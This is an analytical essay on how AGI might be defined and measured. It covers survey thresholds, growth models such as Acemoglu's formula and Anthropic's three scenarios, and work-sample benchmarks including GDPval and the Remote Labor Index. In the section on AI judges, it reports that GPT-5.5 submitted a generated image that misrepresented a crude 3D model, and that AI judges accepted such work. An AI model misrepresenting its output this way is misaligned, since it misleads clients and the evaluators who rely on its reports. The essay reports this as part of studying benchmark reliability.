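Surveys of AI researchers use stricter thresholds, but the thresholds differ between surveys. Sarma and colleagues report two definitions of "high-level machine intelligence". In a survey by Müller and Bostrom, it means a machine that is at least as good as an ordinary person at most professions. In a later and larger survey by Grace and colleagues, it means machines that outperform people at every task. A system could meet the first definition decades before the second, because it would fail the second if it didn't outperform people at even a few tasks.

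Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", which concerns every occupation rather than every task. In their 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. The gap is puzzling, since occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability, but they also list it as an effect of the question's wording, which probably explains a good deal of it. The forecast for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which suggests that respondents had no firm view of what they were predicting.

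These criteria leave no room for argument over what "most" means, and they are unlikely to produce false alarms. But because they require AI to do everything, they would be met last. Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI in a similar way, as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and they treat this as equivalent to Karnofsky's comparison. Their definition is much stricter, since the steam engine transformed the economy without doing every job. On 15 September 2026, they accepted that there was evidence for classifying existing models as AGI, but said that the economic transformation had not yet occurred.

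### Ability without reference to the economy

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, rates a system on how well it does each task and on how many kinds of task it can do. This distinguishes a program that excels only at chess from one that does many tasks moderately well. Todd explains that the comparison is with people skilled at the task, because employers don't hire at random. A system becomes "competent AGI" when it matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" at the 90th. The range includes planning, self-evaluation and other tasks that involve thinking about one's own thinking.

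Having several levels lets assessors describe progress without declaring that AGI has been reached. The framework's 2025 update rated the systems of the time as "emerging AGI", below competent, but it came before the models of autumn 2026. It is difficult to decide what "a wide range" means. A system might beat 95% of translators, 60% of accountants and 20% of event planners, and its level would then depend on which tasks the tester included and how many failures they allowed. Fletcher and Khan consider this the framework's central unsolved problem.

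Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors decide in advance which abilities to test. They use a well-tested theory of human cognition to divide intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious gaps in long-term memory. Testers can repeat the exercise on every new model, and the breakdown by domain is informative even for readers who don't care about AGI.

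The total score is less informative than the scores for each domain, because an average can hide a weakness that limits the work a system can do. If the ten domains count equally, a system that is perfect in nine and has no long-term memory scores 90%, which looks close to human. But an employee who forgot every client overnight would be of little use to an accounting firm. Todd doubts that even 100% would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

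François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring skill at all. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs to learn something new. In Fletcher and Khan's account, he argues that developers can raise performance on a task with enough data or narrow tuning, and that the resulting performance reveals little about how the system will handle anything unfamiliar.

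Suppose two systems each get 95% of tax returns right, one after training on ten million returns and the other after reading the tax code and 200 examples. On Chollet's definition, the second is far more intelligent because it learned from far less data. An accounting firm would notice the difference only when the tax law changed. The definition therefore gives some indication of how well a system would cope outside test conditions, but it sets no threshold for AGI. It also doesn't measure usefulness, and a system that learned slowly could still transform an economy if it had already learned most office work.

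Ability tests give the earliest signal of any criterion, sometimes before a product is on sale, but they are also the easiest to game. Developers can train on similar questions, and the result can depend on which tools the tester allows. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a future AI agent that plays superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. Whether that counts as an ability depends on whether the tester permits an internet connection. Even a fair test can wrongly suggest an economic transition, since a system may match an accountant at every task on the list and still cost too much to employ.

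### The case against a threshold

In 2025, when some commentators were calling OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against looking for any such criterion. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a meaningful milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects on the world were immediate. In their view, AGI has neither property, because no particular level of capability has special significance and the economic effects will arrive over decades as firms develop products, retrain staff and reorganise. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

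They also think that no definition of AGI can both be testable and capture the effects people care about, because it has to refer to a system's properties, which are only weakly linked to those effects. Under the Charter's definition, for example, whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run experiments on patients, which no test of the system alone can settle. Definitions based on benchmarks can be tested, but they reward developers for beating the benchmark rather than for building something useful. On this view, people will only be able to tell in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

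This criticism of announcements like Brockman's and Huang's is persuasive. Huang's declaration of AGI on 6 September would not have helped an accounting firm decide whether to buy Astra, and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to run careful experiments first would have been more useful. The argument about timing is weaker because it relies on earlier technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption. A retrospective judgement is also of little use to anyone who has to prepare, especially if Open Philanthropy is right that outcomes can be settled long before they are visible.

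The main reply is that some AI capabilities matter before they are widely used. Sarma and colleagues argue that systems well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. Slow adoption offers little protection, because a single malicious user could use such a system to break into hospital networks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted safety frameworks that call for stronger precautions when a model reaches specific dangerous capabilities. Sarma and colleagues conclude that safety policy should be based on capability, while policy on jobs and education can wait for evidence of economic change.

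A developer could use AI that improves AI entirely in-house, so progress could speed up without any other firm adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to unlimited acceleration, but they concede that they could be wrong and that early warning systems are important. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, since a system could have it without being AGI, or be AGI without having it.

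That concession brings Narayanan and Kapoor closer to their critics than the "milestone" debate suggests. Todd, who thinks AGI could lead to explosive growth, also recommends talking about something more precise, such as AI that can automate coding, automate AI research, or do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost. Both sides could agree to watch for abilities like these, but they would still disagree about control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, meaning the access and authority that people give a system, and they expect businesses and regulators to withhold power from AI that nobody can supervise. That is a prediction about how people will behave under commercial pressure, so a definition of AGI can't settle it.

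### One invented economy

In a hypothetical country a few years from now, with the rest of the world looking the same, employers in hiring trials prefer AI for jobs that account for 55% of remote pay. Remote work accounts for 60% of all pay, and employers prefer people for all other jobs. Only 10% of firms use AI intensively. GDP growth has risen from 2.1% to 3% because TFP growth has doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%. The best AI system matches the median skilled worker on 80% of a broad sample of non-physical tasks and scores 88% on Hendrycks's tests. It needs many more examples than a person to learn an unfamiliar procedure. It also finds security flaws faster than software companies can repair them.

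| Criterion | Threshold | In this economy | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's comparison | A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | 3% growth, 10% of firms | Not so far |
| Karnofsky's wage test | Tasks worth over 50% of world wages in 2016 | About 33% of pay | No |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level | Potential for broad change that is practically irreversible | TFP growth has doubled | Arguably |
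| Explosive growth | Tenfold acceleration, here to 21% | 3% | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' TFP multiple | Three to five times the average, here 2.7% to 4.5% | 1.8% | No |
| Nadella's benchmark | World growth of 10% | 3% | No |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | AI hired for 50% of jobs by pay | 55% of remote pay, 33% of all pay | Only if remote jobs alone count |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace) | Better than people at every task | Falls short on many | No |
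| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Remote jobs only | No |
| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | Median skilled person, wide range of non-physical tasks | 80% of tasks | Yes, if 80% is a wide range |
| Hendrycks's definition | 100% | 88% | No |
| Chollet's definition | None | Learns less efficiently than a person | No verdict |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None | Limited use, modest growth | A declaration would change nothing |

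The 55% and the 33% come from the same hiring trials and differ only in the payroll used as the denominator. A developer about to sell its shares could therefore cite Mann and announce transformative AI in this economy, as long as it counted only remote jobs. A company that wanted to postpone the announcement could cite Nadella, and neither company would have to misstate a fact.

The security flaws are the country's most urgent problem, but they don't affect any verdict in the table. It would therefore be a mistake for a government to wait until one of these criteria is met before acting on the flaws.

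The criteria also respond to different developments. If a new model raised the share of remote pay for which employers prefer AI from 55% to 85%, the share of all pay would reach 51% and the system would pass Mann's test for the whole economy, while GDP kept growing at 3%. If developers instead released nothing better for five years and intensive use spread from 10% of firms to 60%, growth might well rise, but the system's score on Hendrycks's tests would stay at 88%.

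## Economic models of how capability becomes growth

In 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen expected AI to raise annual US growth by a quarter to half a percentage point. Time's *The Economist Breaking Ranks to Warn of Threats From AI* contrasted his estimate with a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who concluded that wages would collapse if machines could do every task that people can. In their scenarios for transformative AI, output grows more than tenfold within 20 years, according to Korinek's 2024 research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Korinek told Time that he took the predictions of developers such as Altman and Amodei as inputs and asked what they would mean for the economy. Forecasts can differ this much even when economists agree about what AI could do in 2024, because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over and what happens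 to the remaining work.

### Acemoglu's task-share formula

One of the lowest well-known estimates comes from an accounting rule that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024):

**TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks**

If a set of tasks makes up 10% of GDP and AI cuts their cost by 20%, the economy can produce what it did before with about 2% fewer resources. This estimate follows from Hulten's theorem, which holds when markets are efficient and the changes are small.

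Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of US work, weighted by pay. He expected firms to find AI profitable for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of the total. Early trials suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27%, and because labour is just over half of total costs, he put the overall saving at 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The effect on GDP is larger because firms also invest more. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, cites Acemoglu's estimate of extra growth as 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points.

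Those inputs reflect the systems and trials of 2023, and better systems could justify larger inputs. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling both quadruples the gain, to about 2.6%.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to newer data in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic working paper. They calculate the share of GDP by multiplying labour's share of income (60%), the share of work that AI affects, and the fraction of that work which people actually do with AI. They measure the cost saving in logarithms, so a saving of 0.45 means that the cost falls by about 36%. In their middle scenario, the TFP gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

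| Inputs | Work that AI affects | Fraction done with AI | Saving (log) | TFP gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 readings | 14% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 14.4% |

The evidence for these inputs is uneven. For mid-2026, the 14% comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, while the 10% is a judgement informed by a Census Bureau survey of firms. More capable systems could raise the share of work that AI affects and the saving on each task, but the fraction that people do with AI also depends on adoption. Excellent test results are therefore evidence for only some of the formula's inputs.

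The saving is uncertain too. Korinek and colleagues base their estimate on field trials and on firms that use AI heavily, but they also cite an estimate of 1.6 from conversations with Claude, equivalent to cutting the cost of a task by 80%. Using 1.6 in the substantial scenario would raise the TFP gain from 3.2% to 11.5%. But the formula overstates the gain at savings that large, because tasks that become much cheaper also make up a smaller share of spending. The exact version of their model gives about 8%.

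### Why bottleneck tasks limit the gain

How quickly that share shrinks depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily the economy switches towards tasks that become cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, if a task's relative price falls by 10%, its relative use rises by only about 5%, so total spending on it falls.

Suppose an economy has two kinds of task with equal weight. AI performs the first, in quantity *X*, and people perform the second, in quantity *Z*. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is:

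***Y* = 1 / (0.5/*X* + 0.5/*Z*)**

Both quantities start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI raises *X* to 10 while *Z* stays at 1, output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.82. As *X* grows without limit, the term 0.5/*X* disappears and output approaches 1 / 0.5 = 2. Unlimited automated work only doubles output, because the work that people still do limits it. The same formula applies to the tax firm described earlier if *X* and *Z* stand for the speed of each half of the job. Filling in returns twenty times faster raises output to 1 / (0.5/20 + 0.5) = 1.90, a gain of about 90%.

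The result is very different if the economy can easily substitute one kind of task for the other. Output is *Y* = [0.5*X*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + 0.5*Z*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup> for any elasticity *σ* other than 1, and the square root of *X* × *Z* when *σ* = 1. With *Z* still at 1, output is as follows.

| Automated work (*X*) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
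| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution between automated and other work hardly affects output when AI doubles the amount of automated work, but when AI multiplies that amount by 100, output either doubles or grows thirtyfold, depending on the elasticity. Economists can therefore agree on everything observed so far, while the gains are small, and still disagree greatly about the effects of much better AI.

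Research on past technology doesn't settle the value. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, but they report estimates both below and above 1. The right value may also depend on the time frame. An accounting firm can't replace a legally required signature with more form-filling, but the law could change over ten years.

AI could also take over the bottleneck. If AI raises *X* and *Z* to 100 together, output rises to 100 whatever the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed amount of human work on each remaining task, unlimited automation of half of tasks by weight would allow output to double, automation of 90% would allow it to grow tenfold, and automation of 99% would allow it to grow a hundredfold.

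People may also move to the work that AI can't do. If AI displaces half the workers in the two-task economy and they all switch to the other kind of task, *Z* doubles and the limit on output rises from 2 to 4. Retraining a coder as an electrician takes time, so the speed at which workers switch affects growth as well as unemployment.

### How growth could keep accelerating

A fixed bottleneck limits the level of output, and growth returns to normal once the economy approaches that limit. Growth could stay high if AI and robots could do all human work, because firms could then add labour as they now add machines. Korinek compares this with the industrial revolution. Before it, scarce land held back production. Afterwards, machines became easy to add and labour became the scarce factor, which raised wages.

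In a hypothetical economy of this kind, every $100 of machines, including AI workers, produces $30 of output a year. The owners reinvest 40% of output, or $12, and $5 of machines wear out. The stock of machines, and therefore output, grows by 7% a year without any new inventions. If better technology doubles output per machine to $60, the owners reinvest $24 and growth rises to 19%. If technology keeps improving, growth keeps speeding up. In today's economy, by contrast, a one-off doubling of productivity would raise output but leave long-run growth unchanged, because the number of workers wouldn't increase with the number of machines.

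Trammell and Korinek derive the conditions under which extensive automation changes the pattern of growth and labour's share of income, according to a summary of their paper in Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). Even with full automation, land, raw materials and perhaps energy would stay scarce and could become the next bottleneck.

Research is the other route to acceleration. More researchers produce more ideas, but ideas get harder to find, and Sytsma notes that population and training limit the supply of human researchers. AI systems that do research would not face that limit. They might also improve AI, which would provide more and better AI researchers to improve it further. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) asked whether such a loop could produce ever-accelerating growth, or even a "singularity".

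Whether the loop speeds up growth depends on how much each round adds to the next. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 0.35%. At that rate, doubling research effort makes the economy about 27% more productive in the long run. If researchers also become 27% more effective, the next round adds 9% and the one after that 3%, so the gains shrink. They would grow only if a 1% increase in research effort made researchers more than 1% more effective. The 0.35% estimate comes from human research across the whole economy, and the figure for AI research could be much higher. A 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues examines when automating AI research leads to explosive growth, and Ruan describes the conditions as demanding.

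Bottlenecks can also arise inside research. If half of all research tasks needed people or slow physical experiments, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, unlimited AI would only double effective research effort, which brings the long-run gain back to 27%. Aghion, Jones and Jones accept that a need for human input at some stages could cap growth, and Charles Jones contrasts explosive and bottleneck-limited futures in a 2026 paper. These economists largely share the same equations, and the main question is whether any essential part of research will stay slow. A laboratory could provide evidence by showing how much its research speeds up when AI does more of it, though faster coding alone wouldn't be enough if experiments or computing power held the work back.

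### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues divide US workers into two groups. In their model, AI affects only the work of people in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62% of employment, and GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI. The three scenarios run to the start of 2030 and differ in how much AI does, how often it replaces workers rather than assisting them, and how easily displaced workers find new jobs.

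| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI (assumed) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work done without a worker (assumed) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
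| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, wages rise sharply for nurses' aides and electricians, because demand for their work grows and AI can't do it. But total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else better off than without AI. They add that a transfer of that size in response to technological change would be unprecedented.

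The 32% figure depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, which can also determine whether average wages rise or fall under the same assumptions about AI. TFP is only 13% higher than without AI in the extreme scenario, and much of the remaining gain comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. Korinek and colleagues have no direct measurement of how strongly investors respond to higher returns, so they try several values. If the response is a third of what they assume, GDP is 21% higher than without AI and average wages are 9% lower. If capital is available without limit at the normal return, GDP is 43% higher and average wages are 30% higher.

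The job losses depend on a similar modelling choice. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9% because the model assumes employers are slow to cut pay. If pay adjusted at once, unemployment would be 2.6%, but these workers' wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model has no loop from new ideas back to better AI, so Korinek and colleagues build the benefits of self-improvement into the assumed saving per task. The scenario's growth doesn't come from a research explosion, since research funding rises only in step with GDP and the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. They consider that effect a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer also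 thought the model might underestimate how far AI could speed up technological progress.

The model also calculates GDP from the supply side alone, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) observes. It therefore leaves out the fall in spending by unemployed workers, which could lower growth. This omission matters little in the modest scenario but a great deal in one where nearly a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres and any rapid progress in robotics, which could raise growth. Some reviewers told Anthropic that the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

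### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma's report covers a longer period, from 2025 to 2045, and includes AI's effects on research. In "Tool World", AI helps workers and researchers but never fully replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can do their jobs on its own, and firms can copy it as needed. For Agent World, Sytsma assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the economy makes the transition without major costs or policy constraints.

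He runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, but the median gap is only 2.6 points because a small number of explosive runs pull up the average. The report puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three to nearly four times the size of Tool World's. That figure is also an average and does not represent the typical run well. A steady advantage of 2.6 points a year for 20 years would make Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large.

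Agent World's advantage is largely built into the definitions, as Sytsma acknowledges, because the number of people limits growth only in Tool World. The more informative results show what Agent World needs to pull ahead, which depends most on how many AI agents a given amount of computing power can support and how much the economy invests in computing. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. In runs where AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce, Agent World's growth advantage reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045, while partial automation of research brings much smaller gains. This is the bottleneck argument again, since the largest gains come only when people have almost stopped limiting growth.

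Sytsma also estimates what society would give up by keeping AI as a tool. On average, the benefits that his model leaves out, such as greater safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth. But he assumes a safe Agent World, so the estimate can't show that building one is worth the risk.

### From scenario to forecast

Korinek and colleagues write that their three scenarios "are not predictions", attach no probabilities to them, and say that none can be ruled out today. Some headlines omitted this caution. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* announced that Anthropic "sees US GDP soar 32% by 2030", although the article itself explains that the scenarios are not forecasts. The headline of Ferreira (2026) in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, claims that the model "predicts" that displaced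 employees may have to switch to jobs such as electrician and nurse. Both headlines took their GDP figure from the extreme scenario and left out its assumptions. A headline reporting the modest scenario's gain of 1.6% would have been just as accurate.

Other coverage presented the results as conditional. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes an extraordinary boom "if these scenarios prove anything like reality". The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* ("Shock scenarios presented by Anthropic") that the scenarios have no probabilities assigned to them. But it also compares the extreme scenario with an earlier warning from Amodei that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. The scenario's 11.9% falls within that range, but it isn't evidence for the warning, because the modellers chose the inputs that produced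 it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more careful in an interview with NPR. He expects AI to keep improving very fast but to enter the economy more slowly than people think, according to WYSO's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*. He said that if GDP grew as fast as in the extreme scenario, governments would have options that are unimaginable today, and added, "Policymakers should get ready to spend." It can be sensible to prepare for an unlikely but severe outcome, but how much to prepare depends on how likely it is, and the model provides no probability.

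Anthropic's researchers also asked 10,980 US adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. This shows what would follow if the public's expectations were right, which they may not be. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

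A model can show which assumptions a claim needs. The extreme scenario requires the share of US work done with AI to rise from about 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. AI would also have to make that work more than twice as productive, do nine tenths of it without a worker and create no new cognitive tasks for people, and investors would have to supply the extra capital. The model can't show that any of this will happen. Its three scenarios start from the same readings of how much work AI affects and how widely people use it, and Korinek and colleagues find that they diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a GDP figure from 2026 is compatible with all three.

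## Tests on samples of paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", and the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues start from an assumption about how much work AI can do. Since 2025 several organisations have tried to measure that ability directly by giving AI systems samples of paid work and comparing the results with a professional's. The samples differ so much that one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, matched or beat the professional on 71% of the tasks in one test and on no more than 2.5% of the projects in another.

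### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wide range of office work. Its researchers started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, of which OpenAI has published 220. An average task takes a professional about seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares GDPval with two similar tests. In one of its examples, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to send a prospective client a quote, using a price list and World Health Organization standards that the manager must look up online.

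OpenAI scores a system by having experts compare its output with a professional's, without telling them which is which. The experts choose the one they prefer or call a tie. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74%, with wins in 60% of comparisons and ties in 14%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%.

Brand and Burnham prefer the total of wins and ties, because on some tasks the professional's work leaves little room for improvement. That suits an employer who wants to know whether AI could do the work as well as a person. The Charter, however, requires a system to *outperform* humans at most work, so ties don't count. Counting only wins, GPT-5.2 Pro would pass on this sample and GPT-5.2 would be exactly at the threshold.

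GDPval also has smaller faults. About 5% of its tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write now that the results are known. Brand and Burnham also found little information on how OpenAI gets its judges to assess work as a paying customer would, rather than reward a tidy layout.

### The Remote Labor Index

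*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its sample from work that clients had already bought. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, bought examples of their past projects and added some from elsewhere. After several rounds of review, they kept 240 projects. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, and another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though half of the projects cost $200 or less.

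Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They score it 1 if the client would not, 2 if it meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and 3 if it is better. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Although the judgement is holistic, evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

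At the launch in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Much of the failed work looked amateurish. Other failures included videos that broke off early and a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

The newest scores are far higher. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) ("Will AI take over all remote work?"), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports the ranking of 10 November 2026. Two Anthropic models lead, Claude Fable 5.2 with 41.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Opus 5.5 and Astra are one project apart. Fable's 20-point lead is much too large to be due to chance, since even if the 240 projects were a random sample from a larger pool, the margin of error on its score would be about six percentage points.

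The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. Part of that rise may come from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and larger budgets, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though the organisers had already lengthened the time limit and added software when they tested it. More capable models therefore probably account for most of the increase.

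The budgets also give a rough idea of cost. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and 15.8% of its work was acceptable. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. With the same allowance and a 41.3% success rate, the figure would be about $360. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but these estimates leave out the time a client would spend finding the failures.

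### Why one model gets such different scores

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs |
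| What counts as a success | Experts prefer the AI's work or call a tie | It is as good as the professional's, and a client would accept it |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The GPT-5.2 scores come from different reasoning settings, but that can hardly explain a gap of nearly 70 points. The instructions can't explain it either, because both tests supply everything the system needs. The scoring rules do differ. An expert comparing two financial reports could prefer the AI's even if each contained an error that would make a client send it back. An expert could also prefer the professional's report when a client would have accepted either. Still, both tests compare the AI's work with a professional's, and Brand and Burnham consider GDPval's combined rate of wins and ties directly comparable with the Remote Labor Index.

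The low scores on freelance projects have been attributed to the length of the work and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. Later evidence counts against length as a cause. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long a professional had needed, AI systems did no worse on the long ones, and if anything slightly better. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, so an accounting firm would learn more from GDPval and an animation studio more from the Remote Labor Index.

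A pass mark can also make steady progress look sudden. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers to assess AI on more than 6,000 text tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with few abrupt jumps. But the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. These findings are compatible if an AI's drafts improve gradually until many are just good enough for a client to accept.

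### Astra's scores on office work

OpenAI's launch table for Astra has no GDPval score, but it includes three tests of computer work that are relevant to the claim that Astra can do anything a person can do on a computer.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Anthropic model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows with several steps | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
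| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Operating a computer | 72.6% (partial credit) | 65.7% | 70.2% |

Partial credit means a system can earn marks for a task it doesn't finish. If it completes three of the four steps needed to update a customer's record, it might get 75%, although the record is still wrong. So 72.6% on OSWorld doesn't mean Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks.

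The figure for Agents' Last Exam may have the same problem. The test produces both a pass rate and an average score. The older GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 24.0% and an average score of 42.8%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter of benchmark results, lists a pass rate of 30.6% for what appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's table gives that model 53.6% without saying which measure it used. If the table reports average scores, Astra completed well under 59.3% of the tasks.

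Astra did worse on GDPval-AA, an independent variant of GDPval run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which models compete with each other instead of with professionals. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, Sol, on the test's second version. The news site TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts Astra's fall on an economically weighted test at around 80 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. With a gap of that size, judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 39% of the time.

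The original GDPval-AA used an AI model as the judge, so its results should be read with some caution. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on its freelance projects and found that it accepted two to three times as much work from the newest models as people did. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that supposedly showed its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model was crude and misshapen. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it exaggerated the newest models' lead. If GDPval-AA's judge behaves similarly, its ranking of Astra below Sol is more trustworthy than the size of the gap between them.

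The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that people had done on a computer, and Astra's work was acceptable in a fifth of them. This is strong evidence against a literal reading of OpenAI's claim about computer work.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. A model with a horizon of two hours would usually complete a task that takes a person 20 minutes and usually fail one that takes two days.

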